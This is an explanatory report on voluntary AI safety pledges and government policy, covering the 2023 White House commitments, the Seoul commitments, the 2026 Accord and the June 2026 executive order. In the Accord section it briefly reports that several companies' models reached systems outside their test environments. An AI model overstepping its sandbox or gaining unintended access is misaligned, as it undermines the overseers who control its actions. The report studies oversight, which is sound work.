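# "Voluntary" AI Safety Arrangements and Their Role in Government Policy

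## What "voluntary" can mean, and who is involved

Voluntary AI safety arrangements are pledges, pre-release tests, codes of practice and oversight bodies that AI companies take part in without being legally required to. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the developers that train and release them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, the governments of the United States and Britain have built much of their frontier model policy around such arrangements. The European Union has a law, but applies part of it through a voluntary code.

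On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to offer their most capable models for government review and says it does not create a mandatory licence for releasing them. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

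The two are consistent on paper, because a request is not a licence. It is harder to say whether OpenAI acted voluntarily, and the answer depends on what "voluntary" means.

### Three senses of the word

An act is legally voluntary when no law or binding order requires it. This sense is the easiest to check because anyone can read the statute. A company is free to refuse when the government won't make it worse off for doing so, and judging that requires knowing what else the government controls. An arrangement is independent of government when the state neither wrote the terms nor directs how companies carry them out, which is roughly what people mean by "industry-led".

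Suppose a country has no law on AI testing, but its trade ministry writes a safety test and asks a developer called Harbour to put its new model through it before release. The ministry also issues the permits Harbour needs to sell abroad, and a rival that declined the test in spring is still waiting for its permit. If Harbour takes the test, the ministry can correctly say that it was legally voluntary. In practice, though, Harbour was not free to refuse, because it would have put its foreign sales at risk. If a different agency issued the permits and disregarded the tests, Harbour would be free to refuse, even though the ministry would still have written the whole test.

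The Dumfries House Principles of December 4, 2026 come about as close as any real arrangement to being voluntary in every sense. These ten short statements on responsible AI grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. According to the launch text, published in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", and the text sets no penalty for staying out. Still, the principles were not wholly independent of government. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that people from government joined companies and academics in the confidential discussions that produced them.

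The June order is much further from that end. Semafor described its reviews as "nominally voluntary," meaning that the law doesn't require them but a developer might not be able to refuse in practice.

### Four questions to put to an arrangement

That doubt is about the cost of refusal, meaning what a company expects to lose through government action if it says no. A company can expect such a loss without any official threatening it, for example because it has just watched a competitor lose something. Gold (2026) noted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the request to OpenAI came after an export-control order had led Anthropic to pull its newest models. The definition excludes losses that come from customers, insurers or the press, because these can follow a refusal without any government involvement.

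A government relies on a voluntary act when it plans, legislates (or declines to) or reassures the public on the assumption that the act will happen. In July 2024 Apple joined a set of safety commitments that other companies had first made at the White House a year earlier, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) described those commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". After the presidential election that November, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said explicitly that they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). A phrase in a press release is weak evidence of reliance, since it takes little effort to write. If legislators dropped a bill because a pledge existed, or a ministry built no testing capacity of its own, that would be much stronger evidence.

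The consequences of refusing and the government's reliance on companies' cooperation can vary separately, which creates different problems. A government may be compelling companies without the safeguards that surround a law if refusing has serious consequences for them. If companies can refuse with little consequence and the government relies on their cooperation anyway, public safety depends on a promise that a company can drop after a bad quarter.

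Four questions bring all this to bear on a particular case.

1. Does a law or binding order require the act? The answer is usually short. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord, for short) with the president on September 29, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, which is a different thing.
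2. What does refusing cost, and who imposes that cost? Companies seldom refuse in public, so direct evidence is scarce. The next best evidence is the list of things the government can withhold from the company (permits, contracts, export rights) and its treatment of anyone who refused before.
3. Does the government act as though the thing will happen? Budgets and bills are better guides here than speeches.
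4. Who wrote the terms, and who can change them? Under the Accord the companies are to meet and work out standards among themselves, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Yet the deadlines for carrying it out came from a meeting between the companies and administration officials on December 3, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

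People who agree that AI needs rules can still disagree about who should write them. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began work on an industry standards body in September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a cartel. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes a blog post in which Gomez wrote that the dispute was not about whether to have guardrails but "over who writes them".

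### Why governments and companies both like the description

An American agency that wants to bind companies normally needs authority from Congress. It then has to publish a draft rule, take comments on it and often defend the result in court. The agency can ask companies to do something voluntarily without any of these steps.

The testing framework that grew out of the June order did not have to go through public comment, as an ordinary binding rule would have. Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4, 2026. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Five weeks later, policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release the text. The order classifies the benchmark for cyber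 capabilities, which explains some of the secrecy. The order also contains a standard clause under which nobody gains a right to enforce it against the government in court.

Calling an arrangement "voluntary" can also settle disputes within a government. Axios reported that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be had delayed the June order for weeks. Both sides of such a dispute can accept a framework that is labelled voluntary and leaves the consequences of refusal unstated. The order's opening section gives a reason of principle, which is that the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

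Voluntary commitments appeal to companies first because they impose no binding duty. The White House commitments of 2023 contained no explicit rules and mostly concerned future conduct, as FedScoop observed, so it is hard to say at any given time that a signatory has broken one. Voluntary commitments also carry less liability risk, because falling short of an aspiration usually gives a regulator, and sometimes a private plaintiff, a much weaker case than breaching a statute would.

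Complying voluntarily can also help a company avoid setting a precedent. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the post that announced the restricted launch, OpenAI confirmed that it was acting at the government's request and added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It called compliance a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI was open about this commercial calculation, but the statement also reads as an effort to keep one favour from becoming a rule. A company under a formal order would find it harder to present the episode as a one-off.

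These arrangements can still honestly be called voluntary. The law firm Freshfields, writing about a later set of pledges, noted that voluntary commitments have long been a tool of governance, especially for emerging technology, and there are legitimate reasons for that.

The clearest advantage of voluntary arrangements is speed. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to design a framework. But haste also caused confusion. Gold found that, before the framework existed, companies were unsure which agency was directing policy. The request to OpenAI came from the White House, and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

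The next reason is that few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers or could. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that industry should pay for most of a testing body because it would need world-class talent and a great deal of computing power. The US government's capacity to test models has been in doubt for some time. CIO Dive reported that when the Commerce Department reorganised its AI testing centre in 2025, a technology trade group praised the emphasis on voluntary testing and asked the administration to work with Congress on resources for it. The article also mentioned proposed budget cuts and staff departures at the centre's parent agency. The government may therefore have caused part of the shortage of expertise itself, which would make that part a weaker excuse.

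Rules for a fast-moving technology also become outdated. The British government's AI Security Institute made this case in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), saying that AI capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk. It wanted to develop new practices with industry, without seeking to mandate requirements, and said that these could later inform formal technical standards. Speed, scarce expertise and the need to adapt are good reasons to begin with a voluntary arrangement, but they weaken as the arrangement ages. For example, a practice that every major developer has followed for three years is no longer too new to write into law.

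### The bodies involved

- The White House hosts the pledges and makes many of the requests. In October 2026 Trump also created a task force there, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advancing AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government from within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its remit includes setting up "voluntary agreements" with developers, in the wording that SSTI reproduced. By October 2026 it had a new official name, the NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page being its present home.
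- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British counterpart. At its founding the government said that the institute would not designate any system as safe or hold responsibility for release decisions, as Out-Law reported.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The developers sign the pledges, supply the models for testing and increasingly help to write the terms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the pattern of FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote.
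- Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine models with whatever access a developer grants them.

Binding AI safety rules have been the exception in the United States. President Biden's order of October 2023 required certain companies to disclose training runs and testing information for models that could threaten national security (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Trump revoked that requirement on taking office, less than 15 months later. The voluntary framework of June 2026 closely resembles the revoked requirement, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

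| Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House. |
| October 30, 2023 | G7 leaders issue a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers; Biden signs the order with the disclosure requirement. |
| November 2023 | Britain announces its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. |
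| July 26, 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
| July 10, 2025 | The European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the June order. |
| June 26, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. |
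| August 4, 2026 | The White House goes over its unpublished testing framework with selected companies. |
| September 15, 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, a private organisation that would set rules for its own industry. |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord with the president. |
| December 3, 2026 | The signatories accept dates under the Accord: an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by December 31, minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. |
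| December 4, 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, publishes the Dumfries House Principles. |

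## Pledges that stand in place of a law

A company that signs a safety pledge takes on costs that no law imposes on it. Since the 1990s, economists have asked why firms do this, mostly in connection with pollution. Their simplest answer is that signing can cost less than waiting to see what the legislature does.

### What it is worth to avoid a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gives the standard model of why firms accept such pledges. A regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement, and if the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law. If the law has probability p and complying with it would cost C, the expected cost of refusing is p × C, so the firm will accept any agreement that costs that much or less.

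In a hypothetical case, a law on AI testing would cost a developer $200 million, and the developer thinks Congress has a 25% chance of passing it. Refusing to sign a pledge then has an expected cost of $50 million (25% × $200 million), so the developer will sign a pledge that costs $40 million to carry out but not one that costs $60 million. If an election then brings in a president who dislikes the law and the chance falls to 5%, the developer will accept a cost of at most $10 million, even though its products are as dangerous as before.

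The government makes a similar calculation. A 25% chance of a law is worth about a quarter of the law's benefits, so an official may reasonably prefer a pledge that delivers a third of those benefits for certain. Companies can often reach a goal more cheaply when they choose the method, which leaves room for a deal that suits both sides. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), a working paper, shows that such a deal always exists in a model with only one firm. The firm generally agrees to cut pollution more when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the best level for society, though the model does not guarantee it.

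When a pledge is open to several firms, each has a reason to let the others sign it. If four of five developers sign and Congress drops its bill as a result, the fifth avoids the law without having to do what the pledge requires. Segerson and Miceli found that this incentive can make an agreement less likely.

The model leaves out several influences on a company's decision to sign. A company may sign to protect its reputation, because customers or staff would ask why it hadn't. Liability can discourage or encourage signing, since a plaintiff can quote the company's promise, while a record of following industry practice helps the company defend itself. In the model, the government can only threaten to pass a law, but a real government can also withhold contracts or export permits.

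For AI, the model's most important omission is the possibility that a firm won't carry out the agreement. If nobody inspects, a developer can sign a $40 million pledge and spend only $5 million on it. The only government pressure to spend the rest is the chance that a law could still pass after the signing.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines agreements in which a government gives modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach certain goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out something stronger, such as a tax. A company that signs this kind of pledge doesn't avoid a law by signing, because no law was coming. For each AI pledge, it therefore helps to know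 whether a law was in prospect when the companies signed and whether it remained so afterwards.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House, at least, said that laws were coming. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet for the event, named the first seven signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and promised an executive order and a push for bipartisan legislation. The pledge itself is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In its preamble the administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies made eight promises:

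1. To test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, using both their own staff and outsiders. The text calls this "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws.
2. To work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal insiders.
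4. To reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. To help users tell whether a picture or recording came from an AI system, for example through watermarks.
6. To publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests.
7. To prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. To develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

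Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a company pays rewards for reported flaws. But in the seventh promise, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to do that.

The text also had a narrow scope. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not cover any product then on the market, and a company some way behind the leaders could keep releasing new models that they did not cover either.

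In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best, so it now applied to companies behind the leaders. It also loosened some requirements. Companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and had to test and share information only in ways consistent with their contracts. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reported that Apple's signature in July 2024 brought the total to 16.

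Under the same clause in both versions, the companies "intend" their promises to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause gives no other end point, which makes the pledge an explicit placeholder for regulation. The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), likewise called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

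Part of that action came quickly, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It required developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*. This made part of what companies had promised in July compulsory before the end of winter.

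Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody revoked the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* By their own terms, the commitments last until law covers the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so they should still be in effect. However, the terms do not specify federal law, and several states have since legislated on transparency and incident reporting. A signer that wanted to be free of the pledge could argue that those state laws had ended it.

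The probability of legislation, which Segerson and Miceli call p, was fairly high when the companies signed and fell sharply 18 months later. Their model explains the signing well enough, but it gives no reason to expect companies to keep their pledges once the threat had faded.

### How far the companies kept their word

The White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept their pledges, so journalists, campaigners and academics did it with whatever the companies would tell them. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office asking for a statement on the company's progress. A communications manager promised a response by Tuesday of the following week, according to correspondence the Brennan Center (2025) released.

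MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) was the first broad check on the pledge, published on its first anniversary. Six of the seven original signers described what they had done, and Inflection declined to comment. The magazine rated their work on testing as good and found that information sharing needed improvement. It concluded that the pledge had brought better red-teaming and watermarks but "no meaningful transparency or accountability". Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the pledge.

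Bommasani was also one of the four researchers behind the 2025 study, which is much more systematic. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the pledge, and applied them to all 16 signers, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

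Companies earned 53.3% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 out of 30), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The weakest category was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Wang and colleagues gave the category average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower figure fits their reported scores. The category has three one-point indicators, so the 16 companies could earn at most 48 points. Five companies scored above zero and none earned all three points, so the total was at most 10 points, or 21%.

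Companies scored highest on watermarking, with an average of 92.2%. This average is inflated because companies that make no pictures or sound got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other category.

The researchers measured disclosure, and only the sixth commitment was a promise to disclose much, so the results do not mean that the companies broke half of their promises. A company with excellent defences around its weights has good reason not to describe them. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

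A government that has chosen not to legislate depends heavily on companies sharing non-public information with it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for doing so, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The seven first signers scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues doubted that the extra two months explained the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledge better. If they are right, the pledge mostly described what the leading companies were already doing. The study cannot confirm this, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without a pledge. For this reason, Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report what they had changed six months after signing.

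### The Seoul commitments and the promise to stop

On May 21, 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. Anthropic, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates also signed.

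Each signer promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models. The framework would set out which severe risks the company would consider intolerable unless reduced, and how it would stay below those thresholds. Nordot reported that "trusted actors", possibly including governments, would define the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

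That last promise could cost far more than anything in the 2023 pledge, because a company can keep selling its product while it pays for testing, watermarks and reports, but it can't sell a model it holds back. The companies also had no single law to avoid, since they answered to legislatures on three continents and a summit cannot legislate. On Segerson and Miceli's account, they had little reason to accept such a cost unless they expected never to pay it. They might have thought their models would not reach the thresholds for a long time, or noticed that they would be writing most of the framework themselves. Reputation is the other likely explanation, because few companies would want to be the one that declined to rule out releasing an intolerably dangerous product.

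The large American developers published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had issued theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. These frameworks are more specific than the 2023 pledge, but the companies own them and can revise them.

Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures could not keep pace, regardless of what its competitors did. A serious argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on, so the public gets little extra safety. This is again a free-rider problem, in a form that no single company can solve.

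However, the argument was equally valid when Anthropic made the promise. A government that had relied on the pause as a backstop would have lost it when the company edited its own document, without a vote or a hearing.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The oldest of these AI pledges is little more than three years old. Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry created in October 1989, has a longer record. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the programme by the management scholars King and Lenox, was published in 2000.

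An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. The trade association, which had about 180 members, made adopting Responsible Care a condition of membership.

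Members had to follow ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required practices without setting targets for results. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for instance, but it chose how much waste to cut and could arguably satisfy the code by using less office paper. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

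King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. One is that such a scheme can work without penalties because executives embarrass laggards in closed meetings, new norms take hold inside companies, and members learn better methods from each other. The other is that bad performers join to hide among good ones, and members adopt the programme on paper while skimping on the work. A common code can then even make things worse by hiding differences between companies that outsiders would otherwise notice.

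King and Lenox compared members with non-members and concluded that opportunism can overcome the informal pressure of even powerful industry institutions. They argued that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Industries seldom have such sanctions, they added, partly because antitrust law often restricts competitors from punishing one another.

The industry responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King said that more effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. They also have a clear and impartial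 way to evaluate compliance, often through third parties, and a forum where members can change the rules.

AI developers differ from chemical companies in two important ways. Only a handful operate at the frontier, so each has more to lose if the whole industry is disgraced and less chance of going unnoticed. But outsiders have no way to measure an AI model's safety that is as simple as measuring a factory's emissions.

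### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has two of the three things on King's list. Its full title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. The president signed it together with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune carried an agency report that quotes most of the text. Each company undertakes to put in place four layers of "controls and audits":

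1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
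4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor provides the outside check that Responsible Care lacked at first, and the companies' regular meetings on standards are the forum. The Accord differs most from the 2023 pledge on the third element, a threat of regulation.

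In 2023 the White House told the companies that binding rules would follow. The Accord's signers say only that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and add that they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring read this as not supporting immediate codification of the commitments.

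Besides calling the Accord morally binding, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* reported that Trump has argued that too much regulation would hold back growth and weaken the United States against China. He also called the document "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), though Americans can enforce their constitution in court, unlike the Accord.

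So p was low, at least for a federal law that the president would have to sign, but it wasn't zero. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, including independent evaluation by third parties. Some states had gone further, including Illinois, which had passed a law requiring safety audits.

Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that companies facing a small threat will accept only a cheap pledge, and the Accord does look fairly cheap. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring noted, and the Illinois law would require the companies it covered to pay for audits anyway. Concern for their reputations probably did more than fear of Congress to persuade the companies to take part. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, which is the behaviour the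 first layer is supposed to prevent.

The Accord leaves out much that the 2023 pledge contained. None of its four layers requires a company to publish anything, so the auditor can report to the board committee without the public learning the result. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them and allow the public to verify them. The Accord does best on fit, since it deals mainly with companies that train and deploy frontier models, and does badly on public verification.

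The Accord also has fewer signers than the earlier commitments. Four of the seven companies that first made those commitments in 2023 signed it. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although both had scored well above average on the earlier commitments. If the Accord reduces the chance of a law, they will benefit too.

### Deadlines announced by the White House

The Accord had no dates until December 3, 2026, when the signers met the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force. That evening the White House posted a statement through the X account Rapid Response 47, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The wording varies from item to item. In the table below, the verbs in quotation marks are the White House's, and "agreed" is CNA's word from its report on the statement.

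| Date | Step | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | agreed |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "committed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

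A company that "committed" to having standards by January 31 breaks its pledge if it misses the deadline, but a company that "will aim to" hold a meeting by a certain date only has to try. The softer wording is odd because holding a board committee meeting looks like the easiest task. The White House did not explain the difference. Some companies may still have needed to set up a committee of independent directors, which takes longer than calling a meeting.

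These dates do not make the pledges legally binding. The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan reported, and a post on X creates no legal duty to hire an auditor.

The deadlines also make failure visible. A company without an external auditor could say in November that it was still looking for one, but in January it will have to admit that it missed the date. The promise has also become less independent of government, because officials helped set the dates and the White House announced them on the companies' behalf.

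Refusing may also have become riskier. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take action against companies that deceive the public. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline, but a company deciding how hard to try will know that missing one would let down officials who have considerable powers in their other jobs.

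The White House also has a stake in the promise. It can answer calls for legislation by pointing to the timetable it published, but it will be embarrassed if the companies miss the dates. Officials therefore have a reason to press the companies in private and to accept weak compliance in public.

Every item on the list is an input, like the management practices in Responsible Care, so a company could comply superficially. It can form the team, sign a contract with an auditor, publish a plan, write the standards and hold the meeting, and still have controls that fail. The statement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

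### The argument over enforcement

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has defended the Accord, arguing that a public, voluntary commitment lets the rules change as quickly as the technology does. Companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence, and this avoids the usual problems of official licensing. An audit may find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong anyway, the records will help courts tell recklessness from an accident. Cato also argued that the Accord has some force, because the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise.

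One criticism of the Accord is that it has no penalties. According to ABP Live, it relies on companies to monitor themselves and creates no legally enforceable system. Since there is no common auditor or testing method, two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can also pick a lenient one. King and Lenox's work on Responsible Care gives some support to the criticism about penalties. That scheme had detailed codes, annual reports and a formal power to expel members, but they still judged such schemes hard to sustain unless sanctions are used.

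The signers cannot easily impose those sanctions themselves. Crowell & Moring warned that the signers' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. If the companies agreed to punish a member that failed to meet its pledge, they would give those plaintiffs more evidence.

Cato's reply about the FTC is reasonable, but it works better for some promises than others. A regulator can prove that a company hired no auditor, but would find it much harder to prove that the company's controls were not "robust". Cato itself asked which agency or document would define that word. It also conceded that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may come to govern them. Courts might treat the Accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but only after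 years of litigation.

The evidence so far favors the critics' view that the Accord cannot guarantee anything. Companies kept the parts of earlier pledges that were easy or already normal practice, and nobody could find out much about the rest. The Accord improves on those pledges by adding an outside auditor and, since December, dates. But if the audit findings stay private, the public will be able to judge compliance only about as well as it could in 2023.

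Cato worried instead that the missing penalties leave officials free to improvise, because the Accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. Cato asked whether the sanctions would be only monetary, or whether the government might shut a company out of the market with a tool such as export controls, as had already happened to Anthropic.

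## Requests from a government that could compel

Cato's example of export controls is a June 2026 Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to take two models off the market. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries and have nothing to do with whether a company agrees to safety testing. But when a government holds such a power, companies have more reason to comply with even its polite requests.

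The trade ministry in the Harbour example had such a power because it issued export permits as well as asking for safety tests. A rival that declined the test was still waiting for its permit and could not find out whether declining was the reason.

The US government has several powers over AI developers. It can require licences for exports, choose its own suppliers and tell its contractors whose software to avoid. In the first half of 2026 it used such powers against Anthropic twice and also asked the whole industry to volunteer for review before release.

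### What the June order asks for

Section 3 of the June executive order assigns two tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It places no duty on any developer.

The first is to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Since the benchmark is secret, a developer can't look up the threshold and has to ask.

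The second is to design a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" take three steps, according to the text that the White House published:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

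In the second step, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although news reports often shortened this to "30 days before release". Partners can get the model well before the public does. If a developer gave them a two-week preview, officials could have the model for up to 44 days before the general launch.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer, which the administration has relied on ever since, that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer is narrower than it seems, because it limits what officials can do under section 3 but not under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export law without contradicting the order, as it did ten days later.

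The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* said companies could decline "without penalty", but the order does not state the consequences of refusing.

That article also described an earlier draft of the order as mandatory. Trump had planned to sign the draft on May 21 but canceled the signing hours beforehand. According to The Next Web, the draft would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review, given the government formal authority to evaluate models, and required developers to file reports. The leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains none of these provisions. It offers developers a "voluntary framework" in nearly the same words as the signed order and has the same licensing clause.

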